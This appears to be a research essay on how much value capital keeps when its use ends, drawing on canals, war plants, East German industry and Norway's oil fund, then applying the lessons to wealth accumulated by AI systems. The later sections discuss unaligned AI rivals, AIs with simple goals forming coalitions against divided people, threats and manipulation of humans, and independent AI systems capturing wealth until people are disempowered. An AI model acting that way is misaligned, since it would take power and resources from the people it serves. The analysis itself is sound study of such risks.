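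The 2027 budget proposal also responds to new demands, with 85 billion kroner for Ukraine and more money for defence, hospitals and care for an ageing population, according to Arbeiderpartiet's *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens forslag til statsbudsjett* (2026), a summary from the governing Labour Party. The finance ministry now calculates that the government will have to find 8 billion kroner for the years 2028 to 2030, as Skard (2026) notes in the commentary *Vi er feite, og slankekuren starter snart* ("We are fat, and the diet starts soon"). That gap is only about 1% of one year's oil spending.

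Politicians also disagree about what the fund should own. The budget deal for 2026 included a clause asking the government to press Norges Bank on whether the fund's investments were consistent with the Genocide Convention, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Socialist Left party wanted the fund to sell its Israeli investments but could not get this into the deal, according to The Local's *Cheaper transport and dental care* (2025). Even while Norway put off deciding how to spend its wealth, somebody had to decide from the start which companies it was willing to profit from.

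### One owner can sell, but the world can't

Norway needed a buyer or seller for every trade. Customers bought its oil, and shareholders around the world sold it shares in companies. When the fund later sold its shares in oil producers, other investors took on those shares and their risk.

Suppose one country owns oil worth $100 billion, another owns car factories worth $100 billion, and they exchange half of what they have. If the oil then becomes worthless, each country loses $50 billion. Without the exchange, the first country would have lost the full $100 billion. Sharing the loss makes it easier to bear, but the two countries together still lose $100 billion.

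Timing matters for the same reason. Norway sold over decades in which buyers disagreed about the future of oil or didn't think much about it. An owner who waits until most investors expect strict climate policy will find few buyers at the old price.

It also helps that the fund is small relative to the market. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it can trade without needing buyers for a large part of the world economy. A fund 67 times as large would own all of them and have hardly anyone to sell to.

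Even Norway could not quickly turn its whole fund into hospitals and schools. Spending from the fund in 2026 came to 12.6% of the normal yearly output of the mainland economy, which excludes offshore oil, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). The whole fund is worth nearly five years of mainland output. If the government tried to spend it all at home within a few years, it would mostly bid up the wages of the builders and nurses the country already has. To get much more for its money, Norway would have to buy from foreigners willing to make what it wanted. That is easy for a country of fewer than six million people, but if every rich country sold its shares at once to pay for the care of its elderly, they would all be competing for buyers and nurses.

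## What decided how much wealth survived

Some owners in these cases recovered nearly everything they spent, while others had to pay buyers to take the asset. The percentages below can't be used to rank the cases because they come from share prices, sale prices and accounts, which measure different things.

| What people built | What changed | Notice | Share recovered | Share of what | Who gained from later use |
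|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British canals | Technology | About 15 years for most canals | Less than 30% | Share price in 1824 | Traders, through lower tolls, and later holidaymakers |
| Pennsylvania's Main Line | Technology | Warnings before construction began | At most 75% | Construction cost | The Pennsylvania Railroad |
| American war plants and other surplus | Goal | Almost none | 28% overall, 0% to 98% for individual plants | Original cost | Firms that bought cheaply, and workers nearby |
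| Californian aerospace equipment | Goal | About a year, after several years of decline | 28% | Replacement cost | Metalworking firms, dealers and other aerospace firms |
| East German industry | Goal and technology | Less than five months | 59% before the seller's costs, less than nothing after them | Assets in the Treuhand's opening accounts | Mainly West German buyers |
| Fossil-fuel reserves and power plants | Goal and technology | Decades | Not yet known | Expected profits or money invested | Not yet known |
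| Norway's oil fund | Nothing, since its purpose was open | Not needed | About 410% | Money paid in, minus withdrawals | Norwegians |

The two figures are both 28% by coincidence. The war surplus figure compares sale prices with the property's original cost, regardless of wear. It also leaves out everything the government gave away, scrapped or otherwise disposed of. Including that property would lower the figure to about 16%. The aerospace figure compares sale prices with the cost of equally old machines, so it excludes the value lost to ordinary ageing.

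The canal figure depends on when a shareholder bought. Credit Suisse (2015) reproduces an index of canal share prices that rose by 140% between 1816 and 1824, then fell by more than 70% over the next quarter of a century. Someone who bought in 1816 and held throughout lost about 30%, compared with more than 70% for someone who bought at the peak. The index leaves out the dividends that both received. East Germany's 59% depends just as much on the starting estimate, since it would be 11% if measured against the Treuhand's own estimate of October 1990.

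Comparisons within a single case are more reliable, because the seller, the period and the measure are the same. They suggest that seven things affected how much owners kept: how similar the asset's next use was to its first, how easily it could be moved, how many buyers there were, how much notice the owner had, what upkeep and clean-up cost, how much the owner had borrowed, and how much the asset had already earned.

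### The next use and the next user

The American government sold its war plants within a few years of each other, but at very different prices. The Big Inch and Little Big Inch pipelines sold for 98% of their cost, while the shell-loading plants brought in 10% or nothing. A gas company could use almost all of a pipeline, whereas the colleges that took the shell-loading plants mainly wanted the land. At the aerospace sales, forklifts sold for 58% of their replacement cost, while the profilers used to cut aircraft wings sold for 16%.

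The end of the war removed the original purpose of both the pipelines and the shell-loading plants, so their owner could not have predicted from that change alone which would keep its value. Goal changes reduced value most where the natural buyers were in the same trade as the seller. Aerospace firms paid only about 34 cents per dollar of replacement cost for machines they could use exactly as before. But airliners sold at almost no discount when the airline industry was growing.

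The next use also has to be large enough, which is why chemical plants can't rescue most of the world's coal.

An asset in the wrong place is more likely to keep its value if it can be moved. More than a third of the California equipment left the state, but none of the buildings at the two fully closed plants had sold. The aluminium plant in New Jersey could not be moved to where electricity was cheaper. Assets that couldn't be moved did well when the next user already wanted them where they were, as with the pipelines and Pennsylvania's railway out of Philadelphia.

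A shortage of buyers lowers the price of even a useful asset. Geneva Steel sold for about two-fifths of its replacement cost and then made steel for another 55 years. Much of the seller's loss in such a sale is the buyer's gain, so society loses little. Society loses more if the asset stands empty, as often happened to the premises of bankrupt American firms in places where few local businesses could use them.

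### A check against bankrupt firms

A pattern in a handful of cases could be an accident, so Kermani and Ma's bankruptcy data provide a useful broader check, covering about 400 firms in nearly 50 industries. The values are estimates, usually from professional appraisers who inspect the assets and assume a sale lasting six months to a year. In the average industry, selling plant and equipment would recover 35% of its replacement cost, and selling inventory would recover 45%.

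| Industry | Plant and equipment | Stock of goods and materials |
|---|---|---|
| Car dealers | 4% | 88% |
| Clothes shops | 8% | 74% |
| Coal mining | 23% | 58% |
| Steel and other metals | 43% | 64% |
| Oil and gas extraction | 49% | 42% |
| Transportation services | 62% | 36% |

Car dealers have both the highest rate for stock and the lowest for plant and equipment. Another dealer can sell the same cars, but a showroom's fittings suit only that showroom. The study's introduction lists personal services as the lowest for plant and equipment, at under 10%, but its detailed table puts them at 23%.

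Kermani and Ma measured how customised an industry's equipment is by the share of design in the cost of making it. They estimate that recovery would rise by 58 percentage points if equipment had no customisation, by 12 if it cost nothing to transport, and by 11 if it never wore out. So customisation matters about five times as much as either of the other traits, which fits the gap between the forklifts and the profilers. The estimates come from a comparison of 48 industries and extrapolate well beyond most real equipment. Together, the three traits explain less than two-fifths of the differences between industries.

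The rates agree fairly well with the sale prices in the earlier cases. Geneva's 39% is close to the 43% for metal producers. However, an auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that if aerospace equipment scored ten out of ten for how easily it sold to other industries, steel equipment would score two. Steel probably does better in the bankruptcy figures because they include land and buildings, and because one steelmaker can sell to another. Selling to another steelmaker would not help if people stopped wanting steel. Oil and gas producers, at 49%, might likewise recover much less on their equipment if climate policy shrank the whole industry.

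Normal industry ups and downs had only a small effect on resale value on average. *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms* (2020), an earlier version of Kermani and Ma's paper, found that business conditions mattered much more for assets that many other firms could use. A machine built for one factory sells badly in any year, but the price of an aircraft depends on how many airlines are expanding.

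### How much notice is worth

The effect of advance notice is harder to judge from these cases. Canal owners had about fifteen years' notice and shareholders still lost heavily, while the pipelines lost their wartime use with little warning and kept almost all of their value.

Suppose a company owns machines that each last 20 years and lose a twentieth of their original value every year. It has equal numbers of every age, so the machines are on average half worn out. Together they are worth 100 and would cost 200 to buy new. The company spends 10 a year replacing the oldest ones. When their use ends, it sells them all for 28% of their depreciated value at that point, the average from the aerospace plant.

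With no notice, the company sells machines worth 100 for 28 and loses 72. With five years' notice, it stops replacing machines and spends the 10 a year on something else. By the end, a quarter of the machines have worn out and the rest are between five and 20 years old. They are worth 56.25, so selling them at 28% loses 40.5. In general, with n years' notice:

loss = 100 × (1 − 0.28) × (1 − n/20)²

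The square appears because notice helps twice, leaving the company with fewer machines and making the remaining ones older.

| Years of notice | Loss with machines of all ages | Loss if all the machines were new when notice came |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 40.5 | 54 |
| 10 | 18 | 36 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Five years' notice would save the company slightly more than doubling the recovery rate. With no notice, selling its machines for 56% of their value instead of 28% would cut its loss from 72% to 44%. Five months' notice, roughly what East Germany had, would cut the loss only from 72% to 69%.

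Owners need more notice when their machines are new, because few machines wear out in the first few years. Most American war plants were only a few years old in 1945, and the newer coal plants in China and India are in a similar position.

The example makes several generous assumptions:

- The machines earn their normal profit until the last day.
- The money spent on something else keeps its full value.
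- Every machine sells for 28% of its value, whatever its age.
- Upkeep, interest and clean-up cost nothing.
- The company believes the warning and acts on it immediately.

The first assumption failed for the canals, which had to cut their tolls long before they closed. The company in the example also has a quarter fewer machines after five years and half as many after ten, so it produces less while it waits.

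The last assumption failed for fossil fuels. Their owners have had decades of notice that governments might restrict sales, but they kept spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new reserves. If the company in the example spends the first two of its five years doubting the warning, it loses 52 instead of 40.5. Doubt can also be reasonable. Oil companies that ignored the warnings of 2011 have since sold a great deal of oil, and they would have lost those profits by stopping early.

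Notice reduces losses more when it is long compared with the life of the asset. Ten years is half the life of these machines, but if they lasted a century, ten years' notice would reduce the loss only from 72 to 58. Fifteen years' notice did little for canal owners, partly because canals don't wear out the way machines do and partly because a canal company had few ways to recover the money it had invested. Shareholders could sell their shares, but the buyers had often heard the same news.

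### Upkeep, debts and earlier profits

An owner who can't find a buyer can wait for a new use if the asset is cheap to keep. The Kennet and Avon canal lost about £4,000 a year in 1905, decades before holiday boats arrived. Clean-up costs can make a free asset too expensive. The Treuhand set aside about DM 30 billion in its opening accounts to clean up pollution, nearly half of what it later earned by selling firms. Closing an old oil well can also cost more than its remaining profits.

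Debt affects who loses money on an asset and how quickly the owner has to sell it, though it doesn't make the asset less useful. Pennsylvania's taxpayers kept paying for canals that the state no longer owned, while shareholders in British canals could lose only what they had put in. The indebted owner of one California aerospace plant sold in a hurry, and little of the plant's equipment went to the aerospace firms that would have paid more.

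Kermani and Ma found no clear link between a bankrupt firm's own debts and the recovery rate of its equipment. This doesn't contradict the aerospace evidence, because their appraisers assumed an orderly sale however desperate the firm was. But recovery rates were about two percentage points lower in industries where firms' debt was 10 percentage points higher relative to their assets, probably because the most likely buyers had less money to spend.

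Earlier profits can make an asset a good investment even if it later loses most of its value, though they don't raise the price it sells for. Suppose a plant costs 100 and earns 15 a year after running costs. If its use ends after five years and it sells for 28, the owner has received 103 in total, leaving aside interest. If it earned 5 a year, the total would be only 53. The early owners of the Loughborough canal had already earned back their investment several times over, so they could afford to lose most of the share price, but those who bought in 1824 had paid for expected profits that never came.

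### Why the stock market outlived its industries

An industry can lose nearly all its value without much harm to someone who owns a little of every industry. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, UBS) reports that industries now small or extinct made up about 80% of the value of the American stock market in 1900. American shares still returned 6.6% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2025, with dividends reinvested. At that rate, money doubles in purchasing power about every eleven years.

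Railways were 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and are less than 1% today. Yet Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares beat the market over that period. An industry's share of the market can shrink while its shareholders do well. Suppose a railway is worth $100, never grows and pays $10 a year in dividends, while the rest of the market grows from $100 to $10,000. The railway falls from half of the market to 1%, but its shareholders earn 10% a year and can invest the dividends elsewhere.

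Railway shareholders needed patience. According to Credit Suisse, railway shares trailed the market badly until the early 1970s, as lorries, cars and airlines took business from the railways. Several large companies went bankrupt, including Penn Central in 1970, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The surviving companies then merged lines and became much more productive, and the government relaxed its controls. An investor who had to sell in 1970 would have missed the benefit of these changes.

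The example on notice helps explain how the market as a whole survived. If the declining industries' share of the market had fallen steadily from 80% to 1% over 126 years, it would have shrunk by about 3.4% a year. The machines in the example lose 10% of their value a year through ordinary ageing, so owners could have moved most of their wealth into new industries by not replacing what wore out. The real decline was less steady, and sudden changes such as East Germany's happened too fast for owners to do this.

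The market's survival is therefore weak evidence that old capital can be converted to new uses. Investors put income from old industries such as railways into new ones such as software, but they didn't convert the track itself. New companies also raised money from later savings. Old industries could fund new ones only if they kept earning income while they declined, which the shell-loading plants could not do once the army stopped buying shells.

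### Failures that attract attention

Most of these cases are well known because so much value disappeared. Choosing them for that reason could exaggerate how much value capital loses when its use ends and how often such losses happen.

Evidence from outside the famous cases also suggests that plant and equipment lose much of their value when sold. Kermani and Ma used company accounts to estimate what listed American firms recover when they sell such assets in the normal course of business. One method gave a typical recovery rate of 47% of book value and another gave 31%. Both estimates are rough, because companies don't report the book value of what they sell, but they are close to the 35% for bankrupt firms. Banks typically lend only 20% to 30% of book value against such assets. Construction equipment, which is fairly standard and easy to move, recovered 55% in a large set of auctions.

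Ordinary sales may make capital look easier to convert than it is, because firms tend to keep assets that would fetch little. When an industry's recovery rate was 10 percentage points lower, its firms were 5 to 10 points less likely to sell any plant or equipment in a given year. Bankruptcy appraisals avoid this problem because they cover everything the firm owns. Only 13% of them date from national recessions, although 40% come from years when the firm's industry was doing poorly.

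A collection of failures can't show how often capital loses its use. If a plant has a 10% chance of losing its purpose without notice, and would then lose 72% of its value, the expected loss is 7.2%, but anyone who reads only about the plants that closed might plan for 72%. Stock-market history gives a rough idea of how often technology displaces an industry, but it contains few clear goal changes. One of the clearest is Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, which left the longest American industry records that Credit Suisse used without a continuous series for alcohol. In Britain, which had no such ban, alcohol performed best of the eleven industries with records back to 1900.

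### Markets that disappeared

Stock-market averages have the opposite problem, because the easiest markets to study are those that survived. The American record is the best known and also the most fortunate. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) uses share prices from 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies an investment by about 24 and the median rate by less than two. These figures leave out dividends, so investors everywhere earned more, but the gap is still very large.

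Including the failed markets makes less difference to a world average. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the research, gives an average return of 5.35% a year for markets since their last interruption. Including markets that closed permanently, and assuming each lost half its value, lowers the average to 4.74%. Over 75 years, the higher rate would leave an investor with about 50% more money. The assumed loss is too low for some countries, since investors in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 lost everything, according to CBS News.

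Markets without usable records made up about 11% of the world's total in 1900. Even if all of them had become worthless, someone who owned a share of every market would have ended up with only 11% less than someone who earned the surviving markets' returns. Over 110 years, that lowers the annual return by about 0.1 percentage points. But hardly anyone in 1900 owned such a portfolio, and a Russian family with all its savings in Russian companies lost them.

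These losses also differ from those of the canals and the aerospace plants because a government that seizes a factory takes away the owners' claim, but someone else may still use the machines. Most of the seven factors affect how useful an asset will be for its next purpose, but none ensures that the people who paid for it will still own it.

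## What the cases imply for wealth accumulated by AI systems

People who let AI systems gather wealth for them could lose it to a rival, or keep it and find that it suits nothing they want. The debate over the strategy-stealing assumption has mostly been about losing to a rival. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, none of which involves resources losing their use.

### Eleven ways to fall behind

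In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of the eleven failures into three groups. Some happen because certain goals make influence easier to gather. Some happen because a player can gain by threatening or risking losses for everyone, which Taylor's theorem rules out by assuming that the players always divide a whole prize. The rest of the nine happen because people want things besides influence over the distant future.

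| Failure | What could go wrong | Finnveden's group |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AI but can't make it pursue their goals | Easier goals |
| Value drift over generations | Later generations want something else | None |
| Institutions | Organisations with easily measured goals outcompete the rest | Easier goals |
| Human fragility | A rival threatens the people whose wishes the AI serves, for example with a plague | Easier goals, other wants |
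| Persuasion as fragility | A rival manipulates those people | Easier goals, other wants |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies win converts more easily than subtle values do | Easier goals, other wants |
| Bargaining | A small minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Losses for everyone |
| Recklessness | A rival takes risks that careful people refuse | Losses for everyone |
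| Coordination | AIs with simple goals form one efficient coalition while people stay divided | Easier goals |
| Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, which could change the best strategy | None |
| Other preferences | People spend on living well while the AI spends everything on the future | Other wants |

Christiano considers the alignment failure the most important and thinks the bargaining failure could also be serious. The last row can also matter a lot. If people hold 99% of the world's resources but spend only a tenth of them on the long-run future, an AI that spends all of its 1% on that future could end up with nearly 10% of the influence over it.

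Value drift comes closest to the problem of stranded capital. Christiano imagines a 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future, who has no good way to make his descendants share them. A noble who trusts later generations to be wiser only has to avoid disaster and wait. But Christiano doesn't discuss the possibility that even a trusting noble might leave his descendants farmland just as factories become the main source of wealth.

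Dai nearly raised the problem in a comment. An unaligned AI might use up things that people will need later to get things that suit its own goal. If people's AI copies this strategy, people may work out what they want too late. Dai immediately dropped the point, because Christiano meant the approach to cover only an interim of perhaps a thousand years, before people reach most of the universe's resources. This is a good answer for energy and raw materials, which other stars can supply, but a worse one for anything that exists only on Earth, such as a species that the AI's factories drive to extinction.

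Dai also asked what happens if people don't realise that a certain kind of resource is valuable, such as a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that if people expect their rivals' resources to be more useful, their AI should gather the same ones. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may know that the opponent is getting better positions but be unable to do anything about it without handing every move to an AI that plays to win.

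Copying a rival has another weakness, which neither of them mentions. The rival gathers what suits its own goal, and this may be a poor fit for whatever people eventually choose.

### A race for space

In 2026 Dai returned to the subject with a game in which the more cautious player gives up. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that only one can win. A assigns a value of 3 to winning, 2 to B winning and 0 to both losing. B assigns 3 to winning and 0 to everything else.

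A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. The button gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance.

B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A therefore expects 1.2 from passing. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once. B gets the whole prize without risk, because A cares more than B about avoiding the outcome in which both lose.

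Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had completely solved alignment, competition over long-run resources would be close to a contest for a fixed total. Dai doubted this, citing the economist Robin Hanson's idea that colonists racing through space might burn much of what they were racing for. In Dai's model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second:

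final wealth = (0.5 − own spending) + own spending ÷ both players' spending

Each player does best by spending 0.25, half of what it has. They split the second galaxy and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had 1. The race destroys a quarter of the total, yet each player still owns half of what is left.

Greenblatt thought a small fraction of a civilisation's resources could send probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so using more resources would gain little. Another commenter added that extra speed is worth very little once a ship is close to the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy and gets the ship there less than 1% sooner. Dai accepted that the argument from speed was inconclusive, but suggested that colonists could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

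They did not settle the question, and Greenblatt admitted not having looked into it seriously. Dai's point about threats holds even if the estimate of how much a race would burn is low, since a player can gain from a credible threat without carrying it out.

### Reasons to expect stranded wealth

Competition would push AI systems towards assets that help them grow now. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated that an economy in which AI and robots did all the work could double its physical output about once a year if it reinvested everything. The estimate uses American government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, with 2017 production methods and no new technology.

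The fastest-growing version of this economy would mostly make machinery, materials, energy and factories rather than consumer goods and services. Binder expects rival countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. An AI that built hospitals instead, or factories that could easily switch to making hospital equipment, would probably grow more slowly than its competitors.

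Much of today's capital has the opposite problem, because people built it for human workers and residents. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) describes a cheap house as almost uniquely ill-suited to benefit from automation, since it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that AI's share of output might jump and then fall back as production runs short of computing power and robots. The size of the jump would depend on how much existing equipment advanced AI could operate.

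Capital built for robots could be just as hard to convert for human workers. Binder points out that a factory can mount a tool directly on a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need to grip it. If people later decided to staff that factory with human workers, they would have to replace much of its equipment.

This might not show in the accounts beforehand. Market prices would be a better guide than the construction costs that East Germany's planners used, but prices depend on what buyers want now. In an economy that mainly makes more factories, the buyers of a machine are mostly other factories. The machine's price could be high and accurate until people decided they had enough factories. Most of the buyers would then disappear at the same time, as they did when the aerospace industry shrank.

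Binder measures growth in physical output because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices needed to measure growth in money. A claim that an AI had made its owners a thousand times richer would therefore be hard to interpret, even without considering what the wealth could be used for.

The proposal also makes a change of goal likely. A canal investor had no particular reason to expect that people would stop wanting coal delivered, but people who put off choosing a purpose expect to learn something in the meantime. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, argues that every generation has been confident about the perfect society and that later generations have found its mistakes obvious. MacAskill expects the same of any ideal that people design today. If he is right, there is a good chance that wealth built around present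 wishes will have to be converted to other uses.

### Reasons the precedents may mislead

Unlike the canal promoters, an AI that knows its owners haven't decided how to use the wealth it accumulates can pay to keep that wealth flexible from the start, much as Norway kept its oil income flexible.

MacAskill suggests that such an AI might aim for a society's equivalent of what the philosopher John Rawls called "primary goods", the things people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. For societies, MacAskill lists material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to benefit from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. The historical cases are mainly a warning about material abundance, which, unlike the ability to avoid war, has to consist of particular things that may need to be converted when a society's aims change.

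Capable AI might also be able to rebuild cheaply. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. Before running costs, an owner who scrapped it after a year would have earned back its price more than eight times over, much as the early owners of the Loughborough canal did. Wages would probably fall as robots spread, so later buyers would earn less.

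Binder adds that the machines and materials used for factories could make homes just as well. This is plausible for excavators and general-purpose robots. But the aerospace plant's machine tools sold for only 37 cents per dollar of replacement cost, even though machine tools also sound general-purpose. How much of an automated economy could switch to building homes would depend on details that aren't in tables of 402 industries.

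When rebuilding becomes cheaper, existing assets lose value. If a new factory costs a tenth of what it used to, an old one that does the same job is worth about a tenth as much. A larger share of the owner's wealth would then lie in energy, materials and the knowledge of how to build things, which may be easier to repurpose than the factory.

Christiano gives a broader reason for doubting the precedents. He thinks present decisions hardly affect which long-term futures are possible, because this depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. People could reach more stars by leaving sooner, but their decisions change the departure date by decades, while astronomical events take "millions of millennia". If people wasted everything they had built on Earth and needed 50 years to replace it, they would lose almost nothing on that scale, because 50 years is 0.000005% of a billion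 years.

This argument is persuasive for someone who cares mainly about the very distant future and is sure of reaching it, but it means little to someone who wants good hospitals this century. It also assumes that nobody else claims the stars during those 50 years.

### Equal losses and unequal ones

The strategy-stealing assumption concerns people's share of influence. If everyone's factories lose 72% of their value, everyone is poorer but each party's share stays the same. The danger to people's share comes from a rival that already knows what it wants and will never have to convert its assets to another use.

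Suppose people and such a rival each start with wealth of 1. The rival's wealth grows by 30% a year. People can build either flexible assets, which grow by 28% a year and convert without loss, or specialised assets, which match the rival's growth. After 20 years they decide what they want. If they built specialised assets, they convert everything and keep 28 cents on the dollar, the average from the aerospace plant.

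| What people built | People's wealth after 20 years | Wealth after conversion | People's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible assets | 139 | 139 | 42% |
| Specialised assets | 190 | 53 | 22% |
| Specialised assets, and the rival has to convert too | 190 | 53 | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much growth an AI would give up for flexibility, and machines from a missile factory may be a poor guide to what AI systems would build. Flexible assets would probably also lose some value when converted. If they kept 80%, people's share would be 37% instead of 42%.

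The advantage of flexibility depends on how likely people are to need it. In this example, flexible assets leave people with 73% as much wealth as specialised assets would if their purpose never changed. Flexible assets are therefore better on average when the chance of having to convert all the specialised assets is above about 37%. If people would probably keep the goal that the specialised assets already serve, those assets are the better choice because they grow faster.

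Holding flexible assets also means giving up more wealth the longer people wait. A gap of two percentage points in growth compounds, whereas people pay the cost of conversion only once. After about 82 years, the specialised assets would be worth more than the flexible ones, even after conversion. With a decision due in 20 years, people could accept a much larger gap, since flexible assets growing by only 22% a year would do as well as specialised ones growing by 30%.

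In Christiano's original example, people start with 99% of everything, so the effect on shares is very small. After 20 years, the AI's share would rise from 1% to 1.4% if people built flexible assets and to 3.5% if they built specialised assets and converted them. People would still lose most of their wealth with specialised assets, so a large majority risks more from owning the wrong assets than from losing its lead. As Christiano notes, a large majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of trying to outgrow it.

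Spending on present needs could reduce people's share more than flexibility does. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, and about every 12 months if it reinvested everything. If people and a rival started equal, and people reinvested half their output while the rival reinvested everything, people would have 20% of the total after five years.

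A lost share may be hard to win back. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* describes a simple model in which owners who reinvest everything keep their share of the world's resources, while those who spend some gradually lose theirs. Eventually the most patient owners hold almost everything, and the shares stop changing. History has not worked like this, partly because people are the most important resource and no generation can control the next. Machines can belong to whoever builds them, so Christiano thinks the model could describe a world run by machine intelligence, though he calls this "very far from certain".

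### What fast growth repairs

Rapid growth makes a stock of capital very young. If the stock doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old, so people can change most of it within a few years by redirecting new construction, without converting anything already built.

| Growth a year | Share of the stock built in the last year | Share built in the last five years | Years to regrow after losing 72% |
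|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 14% | 43 |
| 30% | 23% | 73% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 50% | 97% | 1.8 |

The table leaves out wear and replacement, and including them would make the stock even younger. Trammell and Patel use the same reasoning to explain how quickly investors could escape a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, and within a year if it is 100%.

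People can redirect the wealth late only if the existing machines can build what they now want. A factory that makes robots can help build hospitals if the robots are adaptable, but a factory that makes one part for one kind of robot can't. People would want the assets at the start of the supply chain, such as power stations and general machine tools, to be especially flexible.

Fast growth also doesn't restore a lost share of total wealth. If people lose 72% of their wealth and then double what remains every year, they regain the original amount in 1.8 years, but a rival that lost nothing has doubled its wealth every year too. If the two had equal wealth before the conversion, people continue to hold 22% of the combined total and the rival 78%. Binder makes a related point about countries. When economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as the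 one behind it.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast growth could become. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources might impose. Binder estimates that growth in the early years would be much slower than a yearly doubling. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because there would be few robots at first and not enough machine tools to make more.

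Robot production currently takes more than a year to double on average, but the rate varies a great deal by type. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot and six months for humanoids, which started from a very low level. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The current supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand. These figures cover robot production rather than growth in the whole stock of capital, which also includes buildings and power lines that take much longer to replace.

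### Will today's owners own the new capital?

People can redirect new capital only if they own it or can tell its owners what to do, and recent writers disagree about whether they will. L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI which replaces workers will further entrench existing powers and give society less reason to care about people. Trammell and Patel go further and expect that, unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will end up with those who were richest when machines became able to do all the work, or with their heirs, and especially with those who save the most.

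The writer Beren disagrees in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. They seemed ideally placed to fund factories and railways, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures. Beren argues that they declined because the new capital took a form they didn't understand, switching to it was costly, and most of the growth happened in new firms in which they held no shares.

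Beren also describes how small losses could add up for the original owners. If newcomers, such as independent AI systems, capture 1% of the wealth in each round of investment, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds. If newcomers capture half, as Beren thinks they often have in the past, it takes one round. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

Stock-market investors survived the decline of whole industries because they could buy into new ones, but buying in may be getting harder. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and ordinary savers can't easily invest in those firms. An index fund that holds only public companies could miss much of the growth of an AI economy.

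Commenters questioned Beren's history, pointing out that many heirs of the European nobility are still rich. Others replied that most noble families were no longer among the wealthy, and nobody produced figures that settled the question. Even if the heirs did well, their share of the world's wealth could have fallen enormously, as Beren claims, because the world grew so much richer.

A more important reply is that the aristocrats had no aligned AI. One commenter imagined an industrial revolution in which the percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to making the aristocrats richer matched the aristocrats' percentage of the capital. The aristocrats would then probably have kept their share. Beren's prediction assumes independent AI systems that accumulate their own wealth, while Christiano's assumption applies to people whose AI works for them. Much of the disagreement is therefore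 about whether people will solve alignment before most of the new capital appears.

The new capital may still not be useful for the purpose people eventually choose. An aristocrat who exchanged farmland for a shell-loading plant would have modernized their holdings but owned something of little use after the war.

### What people could ask of an AI that gathers wealth

People could ask an AI for the recovery rate of its assets, meaning the share of their value that would survive a change of goal, as well as their total value. An AI might report that its factories are worth $100 billion, but would be worth $60 billion if people wanted more housing and $20 billion if they wanted to stop industrial growth. A smaller fortune could be the better one, because assets worth $80 billion that kept 60% of their value after a change of goal would leave $48 billion, compared with $28 billion from assets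 worth $100 billion that kept 28%.

The estimates should exclude buyers who would use the assets exactly as before. Such buyers paid more than outsiders at the aerospace plant, and they would disappear if most people changed their minds at the same time. Converting a small part of the stock from time to time and comparing the result with the estimate would also help. East Germany's export figures provided a similar check on its official asset values.

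Giving notice would take little effort if people could do it before making a final decision. They might not know what they want in a century but already be sure that they don't want most of the land covered in factories. If they told their AI systems so early on, the systems could stop replacing some assets and build others.

Even a few years' notice could help a lot if equipment loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, whereas the usual rule of thumb for capital was 5% to 10%. With three years' notice, an owner who stopped buying processors would have equipment worth 34% of its original value by the time its use ended. Selling it for 28% of that remaining value would lose 25% of the original value, compared with 72% if there were no notice. For equipment that loses 7.5% of its value a year, the same sale after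 three years' notice would still lose 57% of the original value.

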